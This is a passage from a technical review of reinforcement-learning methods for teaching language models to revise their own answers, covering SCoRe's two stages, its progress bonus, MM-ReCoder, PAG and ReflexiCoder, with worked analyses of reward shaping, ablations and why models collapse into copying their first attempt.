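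A model that gains 1.9 points must still be changing at least 1.9% of its answers and fixing more than it spoils, so the fall in the answer change ratio does not prove full collapse. A model that learns to keep its right answers will also change fewer answers, which is an improvement for most models. Distinguishing this from collapse would require the fix and spoil rates at each point in training, which Jiang and colleagues do not report.

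The copy-or-revise inequality suggests why these models kept some ability to revise. Before training, copying would have gained 11.2 points for Gemini but only 2.1 for Llama-3-8B and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and it would have lost 0.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. With so little to gain from copying, the models had more time to learn useful revisions before they stopped trying any. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it rests on a few runs. The experiments also used different model families and training algorithms, and Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on another set of problems.

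The inequality does not fully explain these results. The answer change ratio of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell sharply even though copying would have gained it less than a point. Part of the fall may come from the general loss of variety that also appears after training on single answers.

### Equal scores or too little exploration?

If the two strategies earn equal reward, a collapsed model should do as well on its training problems as one that revises. If poor exploration causes the collapse, the collapsed model should do worse even on those problems, because it has missed a better strategy. In that case, changing how the model samples its attempts should restore revision without changing the reward.

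The timing of the collapse suggests that poor exploration is the better explanation. The tie could only explain the collapse once the model had nearly solved its training set, but in the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the share of changed answers fell early in training. Kumar and colleagues also report that, in their training curves, the plain run learned less well than one that first went through SCoRe's first stage, which would be odd if both had found equally good solutions.

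Tang and colleagues come closest to a direct test. Their model, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, sees a picture of a chart and writes a program to redraw it. Before its second attempt, it receives the chart that its first program produced, or an error message if the program failed. The training problem is similar to that of intrinsic self-correction, although this model receives external feedback. After fine-tuning on successful revisions, the model repeated its first program in only 2.3% of cases. However, when the first program had successfully rendered a chart, the revision lowered the score slightly, by 0.54 points on average.

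They then trained this model with GRPO and rewarded only the quality of the final chart. In the standard version, each of the eight samples in a group had its own first and second attempt. In the *shared-first-turn* version, the model wrote one first attempt and eight revisions of it, and was trained only on the revisions. A third version mixed equal parts shared-first-turn training and ordinary single-attempt training. The scores in the last column measure how closely the text, colors, layout and chart type match the original.

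| Training | Program repeated | Charts improved | Charts made worse | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.9% | 3.4% | 2.6% | 83.9 |
| Half shared first turn, half single attempts | 63.0% | 2.7% | 1.6% | 83.4 |
| Shared first turn | 16.8% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 82.6 |
| Shared first turn, then standard | 21.6% | 12.1% | 8.2% | 86.0 |

Tang and colleagues explain the repetition with reasoning similar to the inequality. Once the first program runs, writing a different one has a negative expected gain, so the model learns to repeat itself. But the shared-first-turn run, which started from the same model and used the same reward for the final chart, repeated its program only about a third as often. A negative expected gain at the start therefore does not make collapse inevitable.

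A made-up example shows why giving all samples in a group the same first attempt might help. Suppose one first chart scores 0.9 and the model copies it, while another scores 0.5 and the model improves it to 0.7. In a standard group containing these two samples, the average is 0.8, so GRPO makes copying more likely and repair less likely. If both samples start from the chart that scores 0.5, a copy scores 0.5 and the repair 0.7, so GRPO makes repair more likely. The effects of unequal first attempts largely cancel out over many groups, but with eight samples in each group they add a lot of noise to a weak signal.

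The comparison is imperfect because the standard version also trained the first attempt and the shared-first-turn version did not. That difference alone probably does not explain the result, because Kumar and colleagues also left the first attempt out of their updates and their model still collapsed.

The second phase of training in the last row of the table was identical to the training in the first row except for its starting point. The last-row model ended with less than half as much repetition and a final score 2.1 points higher. If repeating and revising were equally good, the scores should have been about the same. The higher score may come partly from the model's extra phase of training. Repetition also rose from 16.8% to 21.6% during the second phase, so the incentive to copy was still there.

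Exploration can only help if the model sometimes succeeds. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* applied GRPO to models with too little ability to reason in Korean. The test gave the models 100 GSM8K problems and 100 MATH problems they had gotten wrong, along with their wrong solutions. Training had not led them to correct their mistakes in Korean. Copying a solution on this test would always have given a wrong answer, so the result suggests a missing skill and not just a preference for safe answers.

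More training signal is not always enough either. *Why2Speak* studies models that decide when to step in and when to stay silent. One run had much more usable training signal, but performance still leveled off. Although a loss of variety can stop learning, restoring it does not guarantee that the model will learn the missing skill.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the early collapse happens mainly because the model gains quickly from copying and then explores too little. The tie matters more late in training, when a model that has memorized its problems can gain little from revising. Kumar and colleagues' models had ample opportunity to memorize, since a full SCoRe run of 3,000 steps, with 512 samples per step, would sample each of 12,000 problems about 128 times.

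Training on a stream of new problems, with none repeated, would better distinguish between the explanations, because a model could not score 100% by memorizing answers. Any collapse would then need a cause other than the tie. Tang and colleagues' standard run partly meets this condition. Its reinforcement learning went through the charts only once, and the model still came to repeat nearly half of its programs. But it had already seen the same charts, with the correct code, during fine-tuning.

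## Holding the first attempt close to the original model

SCoRe's first training stage, Stage I, aims to improve only the second attempt. Plain training also rewarded only second attempts, but first attempts improved along with them. In Stage I, Kumar and colleagues add a penalty that keeps first attempts close to the original model's.

### One more term in the objective

Stage I maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(y_2)\big]-\beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

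where x is the problem, y₂ the second attempt, r its outcome reward and π_ref the frozen original model. The KL term has only the problem as input, with no earlier answer or instruction, so it applies to first attempts alone. Whether the first attempt is correct does not enter the objective.

The weight β₂ of this first-attempt constraint is 0.1 on MATH and 0.25 in the programming experiments. The general KL penalty still applies to both attempts, but its weight is only 0.01.

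A training step on one problem goes as follows:

1. The model samples a first attempt from its own probabilities.
2. The training program adds the fixed instruction to look for an error, and the model samples a second attempt.
3. A checker gives the second attempt a reward of 1 or 0. The frozen model computes how likely it would have been to write the same first attempt, and the program charges β₂ times the logarithm of the ratio between the current and original probabilities.
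4. The update makes the second attempt more or less likely according to its reward, and pulls the first attempt's probabilities back toward the original ones.

The first attempt gets no credit for the second attempt's reward, so a correct second attempt does not directly make the first attempt before it more likely. If a first attempt becomes 22,000 times more likely than it was under the original model, the general penalty subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The constraint on first attempts subtracts a further 1.0 on MATH, as much as the reward for a correct second attempt, and a further 2.5 in the programming experiments.

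### Why a mediocre first attempt helps

If first-attempt accuracy stays at Gemini's original 52.6%, copying the first answer cannot raise second-attempt accuracy above 52.6%, but good revision can. Good revision then earns more reward than copying, when the two would otherwise tie. Holding back the first attempt may still seem wasteful, since Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a first attempt with fewer mistakes should lead to a better second attempt.

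Holding the first attempt close to the original model also leaves mistakes for the model to learn to correct. At 52.6% accuracy, a batch of 512 contains about 243 wrong first attempts, compared with about 51 at 90%. The break-even condition for revision also remains achievable.

Finally, the constraint separates the two attempts, which Kumar and colleagues call decoupling. It penalizes updates that make the model better at solving problems in general, because they also change its first attempts. Updates that depend on the instruction or the earlier answer can improve the second attempt without this penalty.

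The KL penalty alone could not hold the first attempt close to the original model. If the original model solves a problem half the time and training raises its first-attempt success rate to 90%, the KL divergence is at least 0.37, which makes the penalty at least 0.037 at β₂ = 0.1. Copying the better first attempts would raise the second attempt's expected reward by 0.4. In practice the penalty would be larger because the wording would change as well, but the gain in reward might still exceed it if the first attempt received credit for the second's success. Without that credit, the penalty only has to counter indirect changes to the first attempt that come through the shared parameters.

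Stage I also leaves two shortcuts open. The untrained model would still gain reward immediately by copying its first attempt. The model could also memorize the training answers and give them only on the second attempt, which would earn full reward without using the first. A widening gap between the attempts during Stage I therefore does not prove that the model has learned to correct its work.

### What happens without Stage I

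Under plain training, the answer change ratio fell early. Stage I prevented this fall, and the model did not collapse in Stage II either, after Kumar and colleagues lifted the constraint.

They also ran Stage II directly on the original model. The resulting model's accuracy on the 500 test problems rose from 59.2% on the first attempt to 61.4% on the second, a gain of 2.2 points. With the full method, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 64.4%, a gain of 4.4 points. Skipping Stage I therefore resulted in 15 fewer correct final answers, 4 because first attempts were slightly worse and 11 because revision added less.

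The difference between the two gains is suggestive but small. The full method corrected 29 wrong answers and made 7 correct ones wrong, so its net gain of 22 has a standard error of about 6 problems from the choice of test problems alone. If we treat the two gains as independent, their difference of 11 problems is at most about 1.6 standard errors, without counting variation between training runs. The version without Stage I still gained something from revision, possibly because it kept the progress bonus, an extra reward for improving on the first attempt.

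### Lifting the constraint

Users also want a good first answer, so Stage II removes the constraint that keeps first attempts close to the original model's and rewards both attempts. First-attempt accuracy then reaches 60.0%, only 1.8 points below the result of training on single answers alone, so the constraint did little lasting harm to Gemini's first answers.

As first attempts improve, however, the model again has fewer mistakes to correct. In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues therefore added stored first attempts, collected by repeatedly sampling the original model. The current model writes a new second attempt after each one and learns from the result, whereas in Pair-SFT the second attempts are stored too. Some distribution shift remains because the model may no longer make the stored mistakes, but it also keeps training on its current first attempts. Kumar and colleagues report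 substantial benefits, especially in Stage II and with limited data, but give no figures.

The constraint also complicates training. Kumar and colleagues list the need for more than one training run as a limitation and suggest merging the stages. Trainers must also choose β₂. The team used different values for mathematics and programming, and suggests adjusting β₂ during training as an alternative, to balance the penalty against the reward.

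A later replication suggests that SCoRe may limit improvement in first answers. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained two open models with their own version of SCoRe, splitting the steps equally between the two stages and using β₂ = 0.1. Across nine benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's average first-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.3%, about as much as with the other training methods they tried. Gemma-2 9B's rose from 27.0% to 32.9%, while the other methods brought it to about 37%. Gemma's results with SCoRe also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, compared with at most 0.5 for the other methods. The shortfall may have occurred because Gemma had only 50 steps to improve its first answers after the constraint ended, but the progress bonus could also have contributed.

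Training failed when Cho and colleagues applied Stage I to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on programming problems. The KL term for the first attempt grew very large, and the reward for the second fell to zero. Setting β₂ to zero prevented this. The researchers suspect that training failed because the model tended to nearly copy its first attempt in its second. If the two attempts are almost identical, a penalty that keeps the first from changing also restricts the second, while the reward pushes the second to change.

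To test this idea, they fine-tuned Qwen to write second attempts that differed from its first attempts, using Gemini's answers as examples. Training then remained stable even at β₂ = 0.25. This supports their explanation, but they had also deliberately overfitted the model to the programming benchmark, which could have made training easier in other ways. Their explanation also fits the stalled learning better than the explosion of the KL term, which should have stayed small if the penalty was holding both attempts in place. Still, the experiment suggests that Stage I may need a model that already makes substantial revisions.

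### Sharing a first attempt instead of holding it

Tang and colleagues separate the two skills differently in MM-ReCoder, a model that turns pictures of charts into programs. They begin with two rounds of fine-tuning. The first uses 160,000 chart-program pairs. After it, the model repeats its program on about 80% of second attempts. The second round uses 7,000 examples of revision from a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, keeping only those in which the second program scored at least 0.02 higher than the first on a scale from 0 to 1.

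Reinforcement learning then has two stages. The *shared-first-turn* stage trains only the eight revisions of a single first program. With R₁ to R₈ as their scores, revision i receives the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_8)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_8)}$$

A positive advantage makes a revision more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

The *full-trajectory* stage is standard GRPO, with a separate first program for each revision. The second program's score determines the update for both programs, whereas SCoRe's Stage II credits each attempt only with its own reward.

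The order of the stages matters. The table compares five runs that each went through the training charts twice. The column for rendered charts covers only cases where both programs ran, so it excludes gains from fixing crashes.

| Training | First program's score | Second program's score | Change on rendered charts | Program repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared first turn, then full trajectory | 83.7 | 86.0 | +0.55 | 21.6% |
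| Full trajectory, then shared first turn | 83.6 | 85.0 | +0.02 | 46.7% |
| Single programs, then full trajectory | 84.5 | 85.2 | +0.03 | 58.4% |
| Shared first turn twice | 82.3 | 84.8 | +0.35 | 12.3% |
| Full trajectory twice | 79.0 | 81.8 | +0.16 | 54.0% |

All five runs had the same number of passes, so extra training alone does not explain the advantage of the two-stage method. Reversing the stages left almost no improvement on rendered charts, even though the model had the same shared-first-turn training. Tang and colleagues attribute this to a loss of entropy. They argue that after training on full trajectories or single programs, the model's outputs vary too little for it to discover useful revisions. This supports the view that revision has to be trained early, before other training narrows what the model tries.

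The model could learn to revise without the larger model's examples. With no fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, it improved rendered charts by 0.53 points, though its final score was 84.9 instead of 86.0. When fine-tuned on only the chart-and-program pairs, it repeated its program in just 13.1% of cases but improved rendered charts by only 0.02 points, so a low repetition rate does not guarantee useful revision.

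The same is true of the finished model, MM-ReCoder, which Tang and colleagues trained with an added reward based on another large model's ratings. They had left this reward out of the comparisons above. MM-ReCoder repeated its program in only 2.2% of cases, but most of its rewrites didn't change the score for text, colors, layout and chart type. Revision raised that score on 7.3% of charts and lowered it on 4.5%. The average score rose from 83.5 on the first attempt to 84.8 on the second and 86.5 on the fourth, partly because the model repaired programs that had failed to run.

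Like SCoRe, MM-ReCoder first trains only revisions and later trains both attempts. But it has no penalty to keep the first program close to the original model's, and first programs improve during the shared-first-turn stage. Tang and colleagues consider this useful because the model gradually trains on first programs that are harder to improve. Their results suggest that a model can learn to revise without keeping its first attempt fixed, at least when it is given the picture its program produced. Training in two stages still takes a lot of compute. The stages took 61 and 73 hours on 128 GPUs, with another 32 GPUs running the model that supplied the ratings.

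### Other ways to separate the attempts

*Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (Ding, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method closest to Stage I. Their model, Octopus-8B, answers questions about images by writing a first answer, a special marker and a second answer in one response. In the first stage of training, they *mask* the first answer, excluding its tokens from the reward-based update, and add a KL penalty to keep that answer close to the reference model's. The accuracy gap between the two answers gradually widened during this stage.

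The second stage removes the penalty and also trains the first answer, but only in examples where both answers are right or both are wrong. If a wrong answer led to a right one, rewarding the whole response would also make the wrong answer more likely. SCoRe mostly avoids this problem by giving each attempt its own reward.

Without the first stage, Octopus-8B's average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 71.7% to 69.8%. It fell on every benchmark, by 0.9 to 4.5 points. These results are broader evidence for a separate first stage than SCoRe's single test on 500 problems, but they measure final accuracy and do not show how much of the loss came from weaker revision.

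Masking the first attempt without a penalty gives less consistent results. Cho and colleagues tested this with Turn-RL, a baseline that trains only the second attempt. On the programming benchmark MBPP, the self-correction gain was 2.2 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, −0.2 for Llama-3.2-1B and 19.0 for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. On HumanEval, which was not used in training, DeepSeek-Coder gained only 2.4 points. DeepSeek-Coder's first attempts on MBPP also improved, from 16.6% to 36.4%, although Turn-RL did not train them.

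Two other methods use earlier answers mainly as material for revision:

- *ScRPO* (2025) places stored wrong solutions in new prompts, samples several corrections for each, and limits the update to the self-correction process. This guarantees a supply of mistakes, but a collection made up only of wrong solutions gives the model no practice in leaving a right answer alone.
- *Multi-Layer GRPO* (2025) trains first answers in one layer and samples several corrections of each in a second layer. Right answers also enter the second layer, so the model can learn to confirm them. As in MM-ReCoder, the corrections of one answer share the same starting point.

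Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, reverse SCoRe's order. They first fine-tune a model to answer, judge its answer and revise only if it finds an error. The first stage of reinforcement learning then trains the answer and the judgment, with the revision masked, because they think a model needs reliable judgment before it can learn to revise well. The second stage trains the whole response. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 43.9% after the first reinforcement learning stage and 48.0% after the second, compared with 46.6% for ordinary GRPO.

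This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that training a model on single programs first makes it less likely to revise. But Han and colleagues also train the model to judge its answers, and it must revise any answer it judges wrong. A model that learns to recognize its mistakes therefore keeps producing revisions to learn from, even as its first answers improve.

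## Paying for improvement between attempts

SCoRe's Stage II lifts the first-attempt constraint and rewards both attempts, so the model can again earn reward by copying its first answer. Kumar and colleagues saw this risk and added a bonus for improvement between attempts.

Researchers call such an addition *reward shaping*. The trainers supplement the reward they ultimately care about with extra reward that should make the desired behavior easier to learn. SCoRe's progress bonus is

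$$b=\alpha\,(r_2-r_1)$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the outcome rewards of the two attempts and α is a positive constant. The training program adds the bonus to the second attempt's reward only. Kumar and colleagues recommend a value of α above 1, and used 10 for both mathematics and programming.

### What a second attempt earns

With α = 10, the second attempt's total reward depends on both answers:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Outcome reward | Bonus | Total for the second attempt |
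|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | +10 | 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The bonus is zero unless the second attempt changes a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. Kumar and colleagues see it as a measure of progress that emphasizes only these changes and heavily penalizes spoiling a right answer. They expect it to steer training away from answering well once and then copying. The total reward over both attempts does favor correction, since a wrong answer followed by a right one now receives 11, compared with 2 for a right answer that is then copied.

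But SCoRe trains each attempt only on its own reward, not on that sum, so the model gets no reward for leaving room to improve on the first attempt. When the model makes its second attempt, the first is already fixed, and a right answer gets 11 more reward than a wrong one in either case. The rewards for right and wrong second attempts are 11 and 0 after a wrong first attempt, and 1 and −10 after a right one.

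### An elevenfold weight

This equal gap has a consequence that follows from the policy-gradient formula. The second attempt's reward can be rewritten as

$$R_2=r_2+\alpha(r_2-r_1)=(1+\alpha)\,r_2-\alpha\,r_1$$

Let *s* be everything the model sees before its second attempt: the problem, the first attempt and the instruction. The average update to the second attempt is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid s)\big]=(1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_2\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid s)\big]-\alpha r_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid s)\big]$$

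Once the first attempt is on the page, r₁ is a fixed number, which is why it can move outside the average. The average that remains in the last term is zero, because the probabilities of all possible second attempts always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid s)\big]=\sum_{y}\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid s)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Subtracting 10 from the reward of every possible second attempt does not favor any of them over the others. On average, the bonus therefore has the same effect as multiplying the second attempt's outcome reward by 11. This follows from the standard reason why a baseline does not bias a policy gradient, but neither Kumar and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues, who use the same bonus in PAG, draw this conclusion.

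An elevenfold weight still changes the training because it makes the second attempt count eleven times as much as the first, instead of equally. The absolute size of the rewards matters less, because SCoRe's optimizer, Adam, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients.

Second, the KL penalty becomes weaker relative to the reward. For the second attempt,

$$11\,r_2-0.01\,\mathrm{KL}=11\,\big(r_2-0.0009\,\mathrm{KL}\big)$$

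When an answer has become 22,000 times more likely, the penalty is 0.1. Relative to what the model gains from a correct answer, that penalty shrinks from a tenth to less than a hundredth, so the model can move much further from its original behavior to find correct second answers.

The bonus does not change whether copying beats revising, however. With *a* for first-attempt accuracy, *f* for the fix rate and *s* now for the spoil rate, the average reward for revising minus the average reward for copying is

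$$(1+\alpha)\big[(1-a)f-a\,s\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the old break-even comparison, and multiplying it by 11 cannot change its sign. For the untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash, revising would earn an average reward of −0.71 per problem, and copying would earn 0.53. The 1.23 difference is eleven times the 11.2-point loss in accuracy from revising. For this model, the bonus would strengthen the incentive to copy, which leads to collapse. The bonus can strengthen useful revision only once the model fixes more answers than it spoils, so getting the model to that point is a second purpose of Stage I.

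### What the average leaves out

The derivation describes the average over many samples. Each update uses a limited batch, where the bonus can make a difference by reducing noise.

Suppose all problems share a single baseline, equal to the average reward. The next table compares how strongly training pushes each sampled answer up or down, measured as its reward minus the baseline, under the bonus and under a plain elevenfold weight. It uses the outcome shares of the finished SCoRe model on the 500 MATH problems.

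| Outcome | Share of problems | Push with the bonus | Push with elevenfold weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 58.6% | −0.1 | +3.9 |
| Wrong to wrong | 34.2% | −1.1 | −7.1 |
| Wrong to right | 5.8% | +9.9 | +3.9 |
| Right to wrong | 1.4% | −11.1 | −7.1 |

With the plain weight, most of the pushing comes from answers whose correctness did not change. These pushes cancel out over enough samples, but in a small batch they can outweigh the rare fixes and spoils. With the bonus, unchanged answers contribute little, as Kumar and colleagues describe, and the average squared push falls from 27.7 to 7.8. Subtracting αr₁ therefore works like a better baseline, one that predicts the second attempt will do as well as the first. If the baseline already accounted for the first attempt's correctness, the two columns would be identical.

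The bonus could also raise the reported self-correction gain through the choice of checkpoint, without teaching the model anything. For every reinforcement learning run, Kumar and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest training reward. If that reward included the bonus and covered both attempts, it equaled 11 times second-attempt accuracy minus 9 times first-attempt accuracy. A checkpoint that went from 60.0% to 64.4% would then be chosen over one that went from 62.0% to 65.0%, although the latter is more accurate on both attempts.

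Other training algorithms also affect the result. PPO and GRPO use *clipping*, which stops an update once the answer's probability has moved far enough in the direction the update pushes it. Shifting all the rewards can make an update lower a probability it would otherwise have raised, and so change which updates are clipped. SCoRe's version of REINFORCE, as Kumar and colleagues describe it, doesn't use clipping.

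GRPO's normalization can cancel the progress bonus. Suppose eight second attempts revise the same wrong answer and two succeed. Each success gets a reward of 1 without the bonus and 11 with it, while each failure gets 0. After normalization, each success has an advantage of 1.73 either way. If the first attempt was right, the bonus also lowers every reward by a constant 10, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group mean. A progress bonus would therefore have had no effect in the stage of MM-ReCoder's training where Tang and colleagues had all samples in a group share a first turn. The cancellation is not exact when each sample has its own first attempt.

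*Incorporating Self-Rewriting into Large Language Model Reasoning Reinforcement* (2025) gives a correct rewritten answer a reward of 1 and a correct answer without rewriting a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer. In the groups it uses, a small positive reward for the unrewritten answer would produce the same normalized update. To soften the preference for rewriting, the method instead divides the advantages by 5 after normalization, which is equivalent to using a fifth of the learning rate on those samples.

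### Two ablations, both small

An *ablation* removes one part of a method to measure what that part contributes. Kumar and colleagues ran Stage I as usual, then trained Stage II without the bonus. The table also repeats the result from the run that kept the bonus but skipped Stage I.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 4.4 |
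| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | 2.6 |
| Without Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | 2.2 |

Without the bonus, the model still achieved well over half of the full gain, falling short by 1.8 points, or 9 problems out of 500. If we treat the two runs as independent, this difference is at most about 1.3 standard errors, counting only the variation from the choice of test problems. Each version also seems to have been trained only once. The result is therefore compatible with either a useful bonus or no effect.

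It also doesn't distinguish between the two explanations of how the bonus works. A plain elevenfold weight on the second attempt should do worse than the bonus if the bonus helps because it singles out changes of correctness, and just as well if the bonus helps only through its average effect. Kumar and colleagues did not include that run, which would need only a one-line change to the reward.

The reweighting account does not easily explain the run without Stage I. With the bonus, that run gave the second attempt eleven times the weight of the first, which is close to the plain training that rewarded only second attempts and collapsed. Yet it ended with a gain of 2.2 points. The weaker relative KL penalty, the lower noise or the choice of checkpoint could explain the gain. It could also be due to chance, since 2.2 points are a net 11 problems.

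PAG, in which the model revises only answers that it judges wrong, provides a second ablation. The judging complicates the normalization, because PPO normally scales all the advantages in a batch together, and the verdicts' rewards differ in kind from those of the answers. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested the bonus with and without a separate normalization for answers and verdicts. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 500 MATH problems:

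| Bonus | Separate normalization | First attempt right | Final answer right | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 62.0% | 64.7% | 2.7 |
| Yes | No | 61.5% | 64.4% | 2.9 |
| No | Yes | 61.8% | 64.7% | 2.9 |
| Yes | Yes | 62.2% | 65.2% | 3.0 |

The bonus alone slightly lowered final accuracy, and the two additions together raised it by half a point. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the verdicts' advantages dilute the bonus when everything shares one scale. They may be right, but the self-correction gain rises only from 2.7 to 3.0 points, and part of the improvement in the last row comes from better first answers. Each figure averages 32 samples per problem, which reduces sampling noise but not the variation between training runs.

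Jiang and colleagues used α = 1, which by the derivation only doubles the weight of the second attempt. They also tried 5 and 10, in both PAG and their own version of SCoRe, and saw no improvement. If part of the benefit in SCoRe came from a larger α making the KL penalty relatively weaker, their experiments would not show it, because they trained without a KL penalty.

The heavy penalty for spoiling a right answer does not seem to help models resist other kinds of pressure either. When Abbasloo and Cheng had other models argue against the answers of models they had trained with SCoRe, the trained models gave up right answers about as often as the original ones did. SCoRe's fixed instruction contains no counterargument, so its training never covered this situation.

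### Charging for revisions

Han and colleagues shape the reward differently because they start from a different complaint. They examined four large reasoning models and found that over 90% of revision steps either confirmed a right answer or left a wrong one wrong. Their model, which also judges its answer before deciding whether to revise, therefore pays for each revision. The second stage of reinforcement learning adds a revision reward to the usual reward of 1 for a right final answer:

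$$r_{\text{rev}}=\begin{cases}-0.1 & \text{wrong to right}\\ -0.3 & \text{wrong to wrong}\\ -0.5 & \text{right to right}\\ -0.5 & \text{right to wrong}\\ 0 & \text{no revision}\end{cases}$$

Han and colleagues describe the first case as a reward for successful correction, but the value they chose is a small charge. They also say that spoiling a right answer should cost more than revising it needlessly, yet both cost 0.5. The reward for the final answer supplies the missing distinction. Leaving aside a reward for correct formatting, the totals are:

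| First answer | No revision | Revised, final answer right | Revised, final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Unlike SCoRe's bonus, this reward affects the decision to revise. A right answer gets the highest reward if the model leaves it unchanged. Revising a wrong answer raises the expected reward only if 0.9*f* − 0.3(1 − *f*) > 0, where *f* is the chance that the revision succeeds, so *f* must be above 25%.

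That threshold can discourage revision on hard questions. If the model identifies a wrong answer but has only a 10% chance of fixing it, it loses an average of 0.18 by revising and nothing by approving the answer. The second stage doesn't separately reward accurate verdicts, so it could teach the model to approve mistakes it is unlikely to fix. Han and colleagues report verdict accuracies from the end of the first stage, before this incentive applies.

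No run isolates the effect of the revision reward. During the second stage, average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 34.7% to 39.8% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 33.5% to 34.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary GRPO reached 39.0% with Qwen and 31.6% with Llama. Han and colleagues also found that their two-stage training beat a single stage that rewarded only the final answer, but that comparison changes both the order of training and the reward.

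### Rewarding a whole series of programs

Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026, not the team behind PAG) used a more elaborate reward in *ReflexiCoder*. They trained Qwen3-8B to write a program, reflect on it and rewrite it, all within one response. The model can repeat this cycle several times but never sees a test result. During training, a separate program runs each version and records the share of tests it passes, from r₀ for the first version to rₙ for the last.

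With the published settings, and for up to five reflections in the right format, the reward for the whole response is

$$R=1+0.5\,R_{\text{traj}}+E$$

The 1 is for correct formatting. The other two terms are

$$R_{\text{traj}}=\mathbb{1}[r_n=1]+0.5\sum_{t=1}^{n}w_t\,m_t,\qquad E=\frac{\mathbb{1}[r_n=1]}{n}+\frac{r_n-r_0}{\max(1,n-1)}$$

Here 𝟙[rₙ = 1] is 1 if the last version passes every test and 0 otherwise. The improvement signal *m* scores each revision, approaching +1 if the new version passes clearly more tests than the previous one and −1 if it passes clearly fewer. A revision that leaves an imperfect score unchanged gets −1, and one that keeps a perfect score gets +0.05. The weights *w* sum to 1 and are larger for later revisions. The efficiency term *E* rewards success and total improvement, and shrinks as the number of reflections grows.

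In the simplest case, with one reflection and programs that pass either all the tests or none, the formula gives a reward of 3.75 when a wrong program is corrected, 2.51 when a correct program stays correct, 0.75 when a wrong program stays wrong and −0.25 when a correct program becomes wrong. These values contradict the ReflexiCoder team's description of the highest-scoring response as one that starts with a correct program and needs only light polishing. That response scores 1.24 less than a failure followed by a repair, and GRPO applies a response's score to its first program too.

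The four payoffs nevertheless largely resemble SCoRe's. The table shows how much more reward a right second answer earns than a wrong one when the model has revised its first answer.

| Reward | After a wrong first answer | After a right first answer |
|---|---|---|
| SCoRe, α = 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Han and colleagues' revision reward | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| ReflexiCoder, one reflection | 3.0 | 2.8 |

In all three cases, the gap is nearly the same whether the first answer was right or wrong, so each reward affects the revision itself much as a plain reward for being correct would. To make a model more careful with its right answers, the trainers would have to widen the gap in the last column, for instance by setting SCoRe's reward for changing a right answer to a wrong one to −21. The model would then spoil fewer right answers but also make fewer corrections, even where this lowered its overall accuracy.

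ReflexiCoder's ablations show large but uneven effects. These are the shares of problems solved:

| Training | HumanEval | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 94.5% | 35.0% | 52.2% | 37.3% |
| Without the improvement signal *m* | 93.3% | 34.7% | 39.2% | 34.1% |
| Without the efficiency term *E* | 91.5% | 33.4% | 42.4% | 29.9% |

Removing the improvement signal lowered the score on LiveCodeBench by 13 points but barely changed it on BigCodeBench. One possible reason is that the signal gives credit for passing more tests even when the program still fails some, which matters most on hard problems. But training still rewards improvement without the signal, since *E* still contains rₙ − r₀. The signal adds or subtracts at most about 0.25, so a 13-point effect is surprising, and repeating it in a second training run would make it more convincing.

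These scores also come from a mode without reflection, in which the model answers once, so they measure how the reward affects first answers, not whether it improves revision. With reflection, the fully trained model scored 95.7% on HumanEval and 54.1% on LiveCodeBench, 1.2 and 1.9 points higher than without it. The two modes use different prompts, so this difference does not measure how much the model gains by correcting itself within one response.

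Reflection had also become a fixed routine. The model reflected exactly once on all 164 HumanEval tasks and on 1,139 of 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks. One reflection is the minimum that the prompt allows, and the efficiency term makes each further one less rewarding. The pattern does not suggest that the model decides how much revision each problem needs.

### Paying for a better chance of success

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, pay for progress within a long chain of reasoning. They divide the chain into *episodes*, stretches of thought separated by words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". The reward for an episode is the change it makes to the model's chance of answering correctly:

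$$r_{\text{prg}}(z;c)=J\big(\mu(\cdot\mid c,z)\big)-J\big(\mu(\cdot\mid c)\big)$$

In this formula, *c* is the problem and the reasoning so far, *z* is the new episode, and *J* is the expected outcome reward. The policy μ is the same model, forced to stop thinking and give its best answer. If 30% of these answers are right before an episode and 50% are right after it, the episode's reward is 0.2. Training adds these rewards, multiplied by a constant, to the outcome reward for the final answer.

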